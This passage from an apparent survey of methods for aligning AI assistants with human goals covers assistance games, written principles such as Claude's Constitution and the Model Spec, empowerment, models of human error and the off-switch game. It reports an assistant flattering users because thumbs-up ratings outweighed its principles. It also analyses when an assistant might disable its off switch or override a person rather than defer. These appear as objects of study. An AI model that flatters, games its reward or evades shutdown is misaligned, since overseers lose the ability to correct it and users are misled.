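Before 2025, researchers had tried assistance games only on small problems, typically with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the style of the video game Minecraft, where a person and an assistant build a house together from blocks. The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The goal θ is a complete plan of the house, and there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Only the person can see the plan. Both players gain 1 point for every correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for every incorrect one.

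PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, failed at this task. An assistant that places a block before it knows the plan is usually wrong and loses points, so early in training it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this version no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own work may gain by stopping the person from doing any.

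AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network uses the game so far to estimate which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, which actions look promising and how well the game is likely to go. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, then uses these estimates to try out sequences of actions before choosing one. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO assistant.

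The assistant also needs a model of the person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models with the recordings. The models included three main kinds.

| Model of the person | Error in predicting real actions (lower is better) | House finished after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
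| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The noisily rational model was far better at building than real people. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell well behind real people. The third model, which combined imitation with planning, closely matched people's pace, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

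They compared AssistanceZero with two other assistants. One worked like autocomplete and acted only when it was confident of the person's next move. The other had learned to imitate an expert human helper, as in the first step of RLHF. In the test with real people, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in random order: alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert.

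| Assistant | Blocks the simulated person placed or removed | Share of the house the assistant built | Real people's rating of its helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than they did alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one session, it built the walls a row too high, and after the person broke a single block, it removed the rest of the row.

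This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a much larger scale than before. It's less clear that they beat RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a full RLHF assistant. They explain that raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, out of context.

The experiment also barely addresses the objection to CIRL, because its participants knew θ completely. The takeaway customer has no such complete plan for dinner, but the participants could see a transparent blueprint of the house as they built. Any block that didn't match it was a mistake, which the researchers could score without asking anybody what they really wanted.

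Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots the same way. Developers would write a large set of tasks. One language model would play a person with a given task, and a second would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated person would still score badly with the judge. For programming, hidden test cases could replace the judge, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs that the person had missed. This approach would remove much of the incentive to flatter. But the judge is given a written description of the goal, so the approach suits people whose goals somebody could have written down.

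### Written principles

A developer can also state in advance how an assistant should treat people who may be making a mistake. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. The January 2026 version says that Claude should consider a user's long-term wellbeing as well as the immediate request, and avoid flattery. It also says that Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and generally favour that right when someone asks for help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves.

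OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, the company tells its assistant to say so briefly when an instruction seems to clash with the user's broader goals, and then to respect the user's decision.

Under either document, an assistant that gets the nine o'clock order would probably mention how the customer slept last time and then order the chicken. It doesn't have to work out whether tonight's craving or this morning's resolution reveals the true θ, because the writers have already decided that the person asking makes the final decision. The writers state this normative assumption in plain English, so anyone can read it and disagree.

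The reminder could help a lot. The customer who gives in to temptation on six nights in ten gets the right dinner from a purely obedient assistant 40% of the time. If a reminder changed their mind on a third of those six nights and never put them off a light meal, that would rise to 60%. An assistant that silently overruled them might do better still, but only if it modelled their weakness correctly.

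Putting a principle in writing doesn't ensure that the assistant follows it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model's goals were clearly not the ones OpenAI intended. According to OpenAI, its reward signals take several things into account, including whether answers follow the Spec and whether users like them. In that update, users' thumbs-up ratings outweighed the principle against sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals wasn't enough without strong tests of whether a model meets them.

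Written principles also leave much open to interpretation. To apply a phrase like "long-term wellbeing" to the customer, a model has to judge whether a bad night's sleep outweighs a pleasant half-hour, and it learned to make such judgements from human writing and human ratings. If both are biased in the same direction, the model may apply the principles with that bias.

### Standards for a social role

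*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a philosophical case for standards of this kind. It objects to three ideas: that preferences adequately represent what people value, that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that AI systems should therefore align with somebody's preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first argue that a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it. A customer's order history may look the same whether they avoid fried chicken out of kindness to animals or out of vanity. Some values also can't be measured on one scale, as with Joe's choice between cake and fruit, so no single reward function represents them. They further argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, since a sadist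 with consistent preferences satisfies it.

They propose that an AI system should instead meet the normative standards for its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. People already rely on roles like this. A good waiter brings the chicken without comment, while a good dietitian hired by the same customer asks about it at the next appointment. Neither has to discover the customer's true θ, because their roles determine how much they should trust the order.

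This seems better than inferring everything from behaviour, since it gives the assistant a defensible way to act when the customer's goals are still unclear or don't exist. But it replaces only part of the inference, because the dietitian still has to find out whether this customer wants to lose weight, sleep better or train for a marathon, and customers can be wrong about what they want as well.

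One objection is that fallible people write the standards. If the takeaway customer can't be trusted to know what's good for them, it's hard to see why a committee of similar people would do better. The committee's mistakes would also affect more people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week and acknowledged that a single default can't capture every preference.

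A committee that writes principles for an assistant can avoid errors that come from haste or appetite, because its members aren't using the app at the time, can take months over a sentence, and publish their work for outsiders to criticise. They are still prone to errors that nearly everybody shares. On those questions each member is more likely to be wrong than right, and Condorcet's jury theorem then implies that a larger committee is more likely to reach the wrong decision by majority vote. In practice, the companies that sell the assistants draft the principles, which falls well short of the negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind.

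### Helping without inferring a goal

The remaining method tries to avoid the question of what the person wants. An assistant may not know where somebody is going, but it can still unlock doors. Researchers measure this kind of help with empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

empowerment = max I(actions; later state | present state)

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information that the person's actions give about the later state, and the maximum is over all the ways they might choose those actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. For example, a customer has 0 bits of empowerment with one dish available and 3 bits with eight.

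Du, Tiomkin and colleagues illustrate empowerment with a person facing four doors. Door A is too small to get through, and door D leads to the same place as door C. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal may wrongly choose B and open only that door. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens B and C, which gives the person two possible destinations, or 1 bit of empowerment. Opening A and D as well would add nothing. In *AvE* (2020), the assistant's reward is an ordinary reward for things like avoiding collisions, plus a constant times the person's empowerment.

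Du and colleagues recommend this approach partly because goal inference can fail when people aren't noisily rational. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the method from a single step to many.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the empowerment approach to a language model that helps people write code. Programmers often complain that such assistants start well and then keep going, adding code nobody asked for. The researchers reasoned that the predictable parts of a program give the programmer little influence over the result, so an assistant should write those parts and stop where there is a real decision to make.

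Their method, Empower, takes a program someone has already written, cuts it at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each following piece of text is. Without needing any human ratings, the assistant trains on the longest continuation whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold that the researchers set. In most of the simulations, η was 0.32, which put the cut-off at about 80%. Suppose the next five pieces have probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95%, 93% and 50%. Their product is 84% after four pieces and 42% after five, so the assistant learns to write the first four and leave the fifth to the programmer.

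In simulation, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With small assistant models, Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline that had learned to imitate the training programs. A language model had also written those programs, so these tests involved no human code.

Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people try two assistants without knowing which was which.

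| | Empower | Untrained model with short suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The result of 14 people out of 18 comes from a small sample, and the reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.03. Participants accepted slightly fewer suggestions from Empower, about 17 each compared with 21, so the benefit seems to be that it wasted less of their time. In this study η was 4, which lets the assistant continue until the probability drops to about 6%, so it was completing much more than the obvious. The rival assistant didn't try to infer goals, so the study can't show whether empowerment is better than inference.

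### When more options do not help

Empowerment requires no theory of which actions are mistakes, but it assumes that people will use their options well. Suppose an assistant gives the customer who picks the light dish over the heavy one 70% of the time six more heavy dishes to choose from, each as tempting as the first. The customer's empowerment rises from 1 bit to 3. By the noisy-rationality formula, the chance that they order the light dish falls to (7/3) / (7/3 + 7), or 25%. Real people may not treat seven similar heavy dishes as seven separate temptations, so the true fall is probably smaller. But by this measure the longer menu is an improvement even if the customer eats worse.

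The customer might also ask for fewer options, for instance by having the assistant block the chicken restaurant after eight in the evening. Many people similarly leave their credit card at home to limit what they can buy. An assistant that only maximised empowerment would have to refuse, because the block removes an outcome and adds none.

The version for language models could also automate bad habits. Ellis and colleagues expect that similar assistants could notice when a person would predictably take an action and take it for them. If the customer orders fried chicken on 90% of tired evenings, the order passes the 80% cut-off for predictability, and the assistant would place it unasked. Systematic errors are predictable by definition, so the assistant would repeat the customer's mistake and leave them to decide only on unusual evenings.

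Empowerment suits people whose goals are unclear but whose choices are sound, such as the newcomer who hasn't yet tried tea or coffee and benefits from having both in the cupboard. It suits the takeaway customer badly. This is a problem for the method because its supporters recommend it partly on the grounds that people aren't noisily rational.

| Method | Source of the goal | Assumption about error | Characteristic failure |
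|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback training (RLHF) | Raters' choices between answers | Raters slip at random | Flattery and anything else that raters wrongly like |
| Learning a reward first, then acting | Evidence gathered before the assistant starts work | Usually noisy rationality | Acting on a guess when it could have asked |
| Assistance game, as in AssistanceZero | What the person does during the task | The model of the person covers their mistakes | Efficient help with the wrong goal when the model is wrong |
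| Written principles | The developer's text | The writers know when to trust a request | Training that departs from the text, or a rule that doesn't fit the user |
| Standards for a social role | Agreement among those affected | Negotiation removes the negotiators' errors | One shared mistake, applied to everybody |
| Empowerment | No inferred goal, only more influence for the person | People use their options well | Extra temptations and automated bad habits |

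## How accurate the assistant's model of human error must be

Unlike an assistant that only widens a person's options, one that infers their goals needs a model of their mistakes, because behaviour alone never shows which actions were mistakes. Critics and defenders of CIRL both accept this, and neither expects a model of a real person to be exactly right. They disagree about whether people could build one that is accurate enough. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, frames the question as how much misspecification researchers have to remove. They can remove some by adding known biases to the model by hand, or by learning from data how people turn goals into actions.

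### Writing temptation into the model

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote false beliefs and temptation into a model by hand. In their example, a small town has a vegetarian café and two identical doughnut shops. Alice takes the shortest path towards the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Her route makes little sense whichever food she prefers. If she wanted doughnuts, the other shop was closer to her starting point, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

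The model explains Alice's route by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1 and a step is a day, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Each restaurant in the model gives one reward on arrival and another a step later. For example, doughnuts might give Alice 10 on arrival and then −6, while the café gives her 5 both times.

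| Where Alice is | Doughnuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 5 steps from the doughnuts and 7 from the café | 0.81 | 1.18 |
| Near the shop, 1 step from the doughnuts and 3 from the café | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Full value, without discounting | 4 | 10 |

Alice heads for the café because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind near the shop. Beth has the same tastes but does foresee it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

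Evans and colleagues' program weighs many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and randomness by how well each predicts the person's route. From Alice's path, it infers that she either is very erratic or prefers the café and gave in to temptation. If she gave in, she can't prefer the café so strongly that she would have resisted. If Beth's route passes a closed noodle shop, the program also allows for the possibility that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

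In the main test, a person makes three trips, two to a doughnut shop and one to the café by the long route. The program gave a 59% probability that this person prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. A version of the program that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as a random error.

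That is 27 people out of 50, which is weak evidence of a majority. Evans and colleagues report a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but 7 points is about one standard error for 50 independent answers, and the 95% margin is nearer 14. The test suggests that people don't simply count choices, since counting would favour doughnuts by two to one. But nobody in the test had a real preference, so it shows only that the program agreed with human judges. Those judges may have assumed that anyone who walks to a vegetarian café is trying to eat well. Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard than human opinion.

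The method could help with the takeaway customer, whose orders alone can't reveal a weakness for fried chicken. Walking home the long way to avoid the chicken shop, or deleting the app on Monday and reinstalling it on Thursday, would be evidence of one. The assistant can use this evidence only if its designer has assumed that people take steps in advance to avoid what they consider a mistake.

### Learning the errors from data

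A designer who builds the wrong bias into the assistant's model of a person can make things worse. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student probably underestimated the work. An assistant whose model included temptation as the only source of error might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft to give them more of it to do.

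Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use this example to argue for learning people's biases along with their goals. They trained a neural network to predict what a person would do, given a map and a reward function. To infer a new reward function, they kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the predictions matched the person's behaviour. The method assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone isn't enough, because the same behaviour could come from someone who always pursued the opposite of their goals. Each of their two algorithms therefore adds another assumption.

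- Algorithm 1 assumes that researchers know the person's goal in some tasks. It trains the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then infers the rewards in 1,000 others.
- Algorithm 2 assumes that the person is close to rational. It trains the network to imitate a perfect planner and makes a first guess at the rewards. Then it adjusts both the network and the rewards to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

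The researchers tested both on simulated people who moved around 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. One type of person planned perfectly. The others were overconfident, underconfident, short-sighted, or prone to temptation with or without foresight. Each of the six types had one version with random error and one without. The table shows the average share of the best possible reward, within each group, that an assistant would get by planning with the reward function it had inferred.

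| Model of the person | People without random error | People with random error | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Algorithm 1 | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Algorithm 2 | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Algorithm 2 without the assumption of near-rationality | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning formula instead of a network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

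On average, both algorithms did better than either fixed assumption. Algorithm 2 failed almost completely without its starting assumption, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

In the first column, however, where people made no random errors, the algorithms that learned systematic errors did no better than a network that assumed perfect planning. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a person who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and the assistant needs to know little else. The exact planning formula did better still, although it was wrong about five of the six types of people. They conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. That seems right for people who make no random errors, but for those who do, learning worked far better than the exact formula. They recommend combining data with what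 psychologists already know about human biases.

For the takeaway customer, Algorithm 1 would need tasks in which the goal is obvious, such as choosing between electricity tariffs that differ only in price. But someone who misreads price lists won't necessarily make similar mistakes about dinner. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### When a wrong model is worse than none

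Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured what an assistant loses by using the wrong model of error. They start from the standard equation for rational planning, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value V of a situation s is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the situation that action leads to. Each bias changes one part of this equation.

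| Part of the equation | Biases that change it |
|---|---|
| The maximum | Random errors, as in noisy rationality |
| The probabilities P | Optimism, pessimism, an illusion of control |
| The reward r | Giving losses more weight than gains |
| The sum of present and future reward | Caring only about the most intense moment |
| The discount γ, or the number of steps considered | Short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting |

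Chan and colleagues simulated people with these biases on 20 random planning problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. They scored the assistant by its log loss, −ln of the probability it finally gave the true reward function, so lower is better. When the assistant wrongly assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, it could score worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour entirely.

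This happens with the takeaway customer, who ordered the heavy meal they don't prefer nine times out of fifteen. The assistant that expected them to order their preferred dish 70% of the time assigns only a 7% probability to their true preference, for a loss of 2.62. If it had ignored the orders, it would have assigned 50%, for a loss of 0.69.

The assistant didn't need an exact model, which is more encouraging for CIRL's defenders. In many cases, an assistant that had the right type of bias but misjudged its strength did better than one that assumed the person was noisily rational. So did an assistant that confused two forms of short-sightedness, such as heavy discounting and looking only a few steps ahead. These assistants still had to know that the person was short-sighted rather than optimistic, for example, and the researchers gave them that information.

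### How a mistake can reveal more than a good choice

The simulations also showed that an irrational choice can reveal more about a person's goals than a rational one. In a small example based on one of the study's grids, a person is walking home for dinner. A restaurant ten minutes away is worth 4 to them, and a kiosk three minutes away is worth either 1 or 0. The assistant considers both values equally likely.

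| Person | If the kiosk is worth 1 | If the kiosk is worth 0 | What the assistant learns about the kiosk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Goes to the restaurant | Goes to the restaurant | Nothing |
| Considers only places within five minutes | Stops at the kiosk | Walks past the kiosk | Its value |

A short-sighted person who stops at the kiosk instead of going to the restaurant they prefer gets a worse dinner than a rational person would, but shows the assistant more about their preferences. The assistant learns whether to suggest the kiosk when the restaurant is closed, and it can remind the person of the restaurant when it is open. But if it assumes they are rational, it will wrongly conclude that they prefer the kiosk.

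The model can be slightly wrong here. An assistant that thinks the person looks four minutes ahead still reaches the correct conclusion, but if it thinks they look only two minutes ahead, it can't explain why they stopped.

In the random planning problems, every bias except overweighting losses had at least one strength at which a person's behaviour revealed more than rational behaviour did, given enough data. A driving simulation produced a similar result. The driver wanted to merge into a lane, and the assistant had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever the weight, so the assistant's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 it would get by guessing evenly among the four weights. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake.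 The loss for these shorter-sighted drivers as a group fell to 0.690, which means the assistant learned about one of the two bits it needed.

This result gives the defenders limited support. Chan and colleagues point out that an assistant can learn more from irrational behaviour than from rational behaviour only if it has a precise model of the person's irrationality. Critics doubt that anyone can obtain such a model.

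### What small errors can do

Simulations show how an assistant does on average, but they can't guarantee that a slightly wrong model will do little harm. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that no such guarantee exists for most standard models. They measure the distance between two reward functions by comparing how the functions rank every possible way of behaving. A distance of 0 means the rankings are the same, 1 means they are opposite, and a value near 0.5 means they are almost unrelated.

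However small the difference between how people behave and how the model expects them to behave, the inferred reward function can be almost the opposite of the true one. This applies to any model in which a small change in the reward function produces a small change in behaviour, including noisy rationality.

The distance measure ignores how strongly someone holds their preferences, so a large error by this measure may do little harm. For a customer who barely cares about dinner, the light meal might be better or worse by only 0.01. If β is 1, they order it 50.25% of the time in the first case and 49.75% in the second. A habit of tapping the top item on the screen could easily account for the difference and lead the assistant to the wrong conclusion. But that mistake would make each dinner only 0.01 worse for the customer.

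The result about discounting is more worrying. If the assistant is wrong by any amount about how much a person discounts the future, the reward function it infers can be almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose the takeaway customer discounts future benefits by 2% a day, but the assistant assumes 1%. Better health that will be worth 100 in 100 days is worth about 13 to the customer today, so they will give up at most that much pleasure for it. The assistant infers that better health will be worth only about 36 to them in 100 days, not 100. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so such an error is likely.

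They prove the same for errors about the effects of the person's actions. But a wrong β does not harm the inferred ranking, which agrees with what Milli and colleagues found for the maximum-likelihood assistant.

Skalse and Abate consider only the worst case, so a single pair of troublesome reward functions rules out a guarantee, even if the assistant would do well with most others. A designer who could exclude strange reward functions in advance might be able to restore the guarantee, provided the true one was still included. The theorems therefore don't conflict with simulations in which approximate models helped. They support Skalse and Abate's advice to check inferred reward functions carefully and combine them with other evidence.

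### Preparing for the worst case

An assistant could also stop relying on a single inferred reward function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose that it keep every reward function that fits the evidence and choose the action whose greatest possible loss is smallest:

choice = argmin over x of [max over r of loss(r, x)]

Here x is something the assistant could do and r is a reward function that fits the evidence. Suppose the assistant is helping someone who always drinks tea, and the tea has run out. Two reward functions fit their behaviour so far.

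| The assistant brings | Value on the first | Value on the second | Greatest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Juice | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Most existing methods select one of the reward functions and treat it as correct, so an assistant using them would bring either coffee or nothing. Juice is the robust choice because it never loses more than 2, though it isn't the best option under either reward function. The designer can also use that figure to see how much could be lost because of the uncertainty. If 2 is too much, the assistant should collect more evidence before acting.

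This approach assumes that the true reward function is among those that fit, which still depends on the model of error. A designer could make a fairly modest assumption, such as that the person's choices are worse than the best choices by no more than some amount t. Suppose the takeaway customer orders the heavy meal on 60% of evenings and t is 0.3 per evening. The light meal could then be better by as much as 0.5, or the heavy one by as much as 0.75. The assistant keeps its worst-case loss lowest, at 0.3, by bringing the heavy meal on 60% of evenings, as the customer already does. So if the assistant knows only how large the customer's errors can be, and not their direction, it can't guarantee a better result than copying the customer.

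### Whether teaching makes the task easier

In CIRL, the person can also choose actions that help the assistant understand what they want. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether this makes the assistant less dependent on its model of error. They first found a faster way to solve CIRL games. Because the person knows θ, the algorithm can calculate how they would respond to each of the assistant's plans, instead of searching every rule they might follow. For a problem with three possible recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The algorithm also works when the person isn't perfectly rational, as long as their choices depend in a known way on the values of their actions.

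In the cooking example, a person and an assistant prepare a meal, but only the person knows which one. A sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread. Soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The assistant starts with meat. Someone who ignores the assistant's uncertainty might add bread next, which goes into both meals. Someone who is teaching the assistant adds tomatoes if they want soup, and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the assistant can infer from it that the person doesn't want soup.

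The researchers then simulated four kinds of people and trained a separate assistant to expect each kind. They tested every pairing of person and assistant on a problem with four recipes and recorded how often the pair made the right one.

| Simulated person | Average over all four assistants | Assistant with the right model | Assistants with the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no random error | 94% | 100% | 75–100% |
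| Teaches, with random error | 91% | 97% | 75–97% |
| Does not teach, no random error | 70% | 70% | 67–74% |
| Does not teach, with random error | 41% | 48% | 36–41% |

In this experiment, teaching mattered more than whether the assistant had the right model. People who taught succeeded 75% of the time even with the least suitable assistant, while people who didn't teach succeeded at most 74% of the time with any assistant. In a follow-up, some simulated people had a systematic bias toward doing nothing, and the person-assistant pairs again did much better when the person taught.

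Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot with 12 real people, who each worked with one assistant that expected to be taught and one that didn't. The assistant that expected to be taught did only marginally better overall (p = 0.08), with a clear advantage only when there were five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. The researchers had told participants which assistant expected to be taught, so the pilot doesn't show whether people would teach without being prompted. Still, many said they had behaved similarly with both, and one described "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible".

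The participants knew which recipe they had to make, and nothing tempted them to make another. The takeaway customer could teach an assistant at breakfast, for example by deliberately ordering salad for the evening, but when they order chicken at nine that evening, they aren't trying to teach it anything. The assistant would have to know which orders were lessons, and if it mistook the chicken for one, it would learn the wrong goal faster. Teaching makes signals less ambiguous and so reduces the need to model random error, but the assistant would still need to know whether to trust the customer's morning or evening choices.

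The 2026 work on assistance games by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues doesn't settle this either, nor does *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), because neither setting includes someone who is supposed to be teaching but gives in to temptation halfway through.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Most of these results come from simulated people. Evans and colleagues used real people only as judges, and Malik and colleagues' pilot was very small. Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building study is better evidence for the defenders, because a model based on a few recorded sessions was good enough to train an assistant that helped real people. But those people had a blueprint to follow, so they presumably made slips rather than systematic errors.

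Researchers rely on simulations partly because they can't observe a real person's reward function directly. If they ask people what they want, they have to assume which biases affect the answers. They can avoid this problem by giving people a goal and paying them to achieve it. Planning a week of jobs with deadlines would be a suitable task, since people tend to underestimate how long work takes.

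1. Participants plan several weeks under payment rules that the researchers know. The researchers use these plans to fit a noisily rational model, a model with hand-written biases and a learned model.
2. Participants plan further weeks under new payment rules, which they know but the assistants don't. Each assistant uses one of the models to infer the rule from a participant's first choices, and then changes the rest of the plan.
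3. Other participants get an assistant that simply obeys. Within every group, the researchers tell half of the participants that the assistant is learning from them.
4. The researchers compare what participants earn, first on similar jobs and then on increasingly unfamiliar ones.

If the defenders are right, an assistant with an approximate model should earn people more than an obedient one, even on unfamiliar jobs, but if the critics are right, that advantage should disappear or become a loss as the jobs change. The researchers could also make the best model gradually less accurate to find the point at which people would earn more with the obedient assistant.

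This experiment could settle the dispute for people who know their goal and lose money when they make a mistake. No payment rule exists for the takeaway customer's dinner. Researchers could instead let the customer use each of two assistants for a month and then choose one, but the choice might depend on whether the researchers asked at breakfast or at nine in the evening.

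## When the assistant should act against what the person says

Milli and colleagues showed that an assistant can improve on a person's choices only if it sometimes disobeys orders. But whenever it disobeys, it may replace a sound order with a bad guess, and an assistant that is confident enough may stop giving the person a chance to object.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this decision in its simplest form. The assistant is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to the person. It has three options.

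1. It can act immediately and leave the person no chance to intervene, for instance by disabling its off switch.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the assistant off.

A rational person allows the action only if it is good for them. The assistant therefore never loses by waiting for such a person to decide, and it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for them. Waiting helps because the person's decision depends on the action's value. The assistant would learn nothing from being switched off by lightning, which is as likely to strike during a good plan as a bad one.

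When the person can make mistakes, the assistant has to compare its own chance of error with theirs. Suppose it is considering replacing the takeaway customer's chicken with a light meal. The change is worth +10 to the customer with probability q, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. The customer judges such proposals correctly with probability p.

Acting: 10q − 10(1 − q) = 10(2q − 1)

Deferring: 10qp − 10(1 − q)(1 − p) = 10(p + q − 1)

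In the expression for deferring, the first term covers good proposals that the customer allows, and the second covers bad proposals that the customer allows by mistake. Deferring is better by 10(p − q), so the assistant should defer only when the customer is more likely to be right than the assistant is (p > q).

| Chance that the change is good (q) | Act | Defer to a customer who is right 80% of the time | Defer to a customer who is always right |
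|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

The same customer deserves deference when the assistant is 60% confident in its proposals, but not when it is 95% confident. Of 100 proposals made with 60% confidence, 40 are bad. The customer vetoes 32 of those and 12 of the 60 good ones, so most of their vetoes are correct. At 95% confidence, only five proposals in 100 are bad. The customer vetoes four of those and 19 of the 95 good ones. They judge as well as before, but there are so few bad proposals left to catch that most of their vetoes are mistakes, which is why deference fades as the assistant grows more confident.

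If temptation makes the customer right only 40% of the time at nine o'clock, the assistant should never defer to them then, because q, its confidence in its own proposal, is at least 50%. If the customer is right 80% of the time at breakfast, the assistant should still ask them then about any proposal it is less than 80% sure of.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for an assistant whose uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

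Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the assistant's best guess, and E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value to them rises. Only the loss from being overruled remains if the assistant is certain, which makes σ² zero, or if the person decides at random, which makes E[π′] zero.

In the paper, the fallible person is noisily rational, so they judge better when more is at stake. Someone who is right 80% of the time about a gain or loss of 10 has a β of about 7.2. With the same β, they would be right 53% of the time about a gain or loss of 1, and 98.5% of the time about one of 30. This favours deferring on important decisions only if the noise model is right, and it may not be right about temptation, which doesn't necessarily weaken as the stakes rise.

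Designers can't solve the problem by making the assistant doubt itself more than the evidence warrants. In the simulations, the assistant was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and exaggerated doubt reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. Wängberg and colleagues describe the same balance in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). An assistant that is too certain has little reason to let an irrational person switch it off, but too much uncertainty makes it of little use.

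### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that an assistant can have good reason not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person.

In one example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

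| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the person does best by approving on the new system and refusing on the old one, for an average payoff of 1. The average can rise to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new-system code and runs old-system code without asking, because new-system code crashes the wrong computer while old-system code does it little harm.

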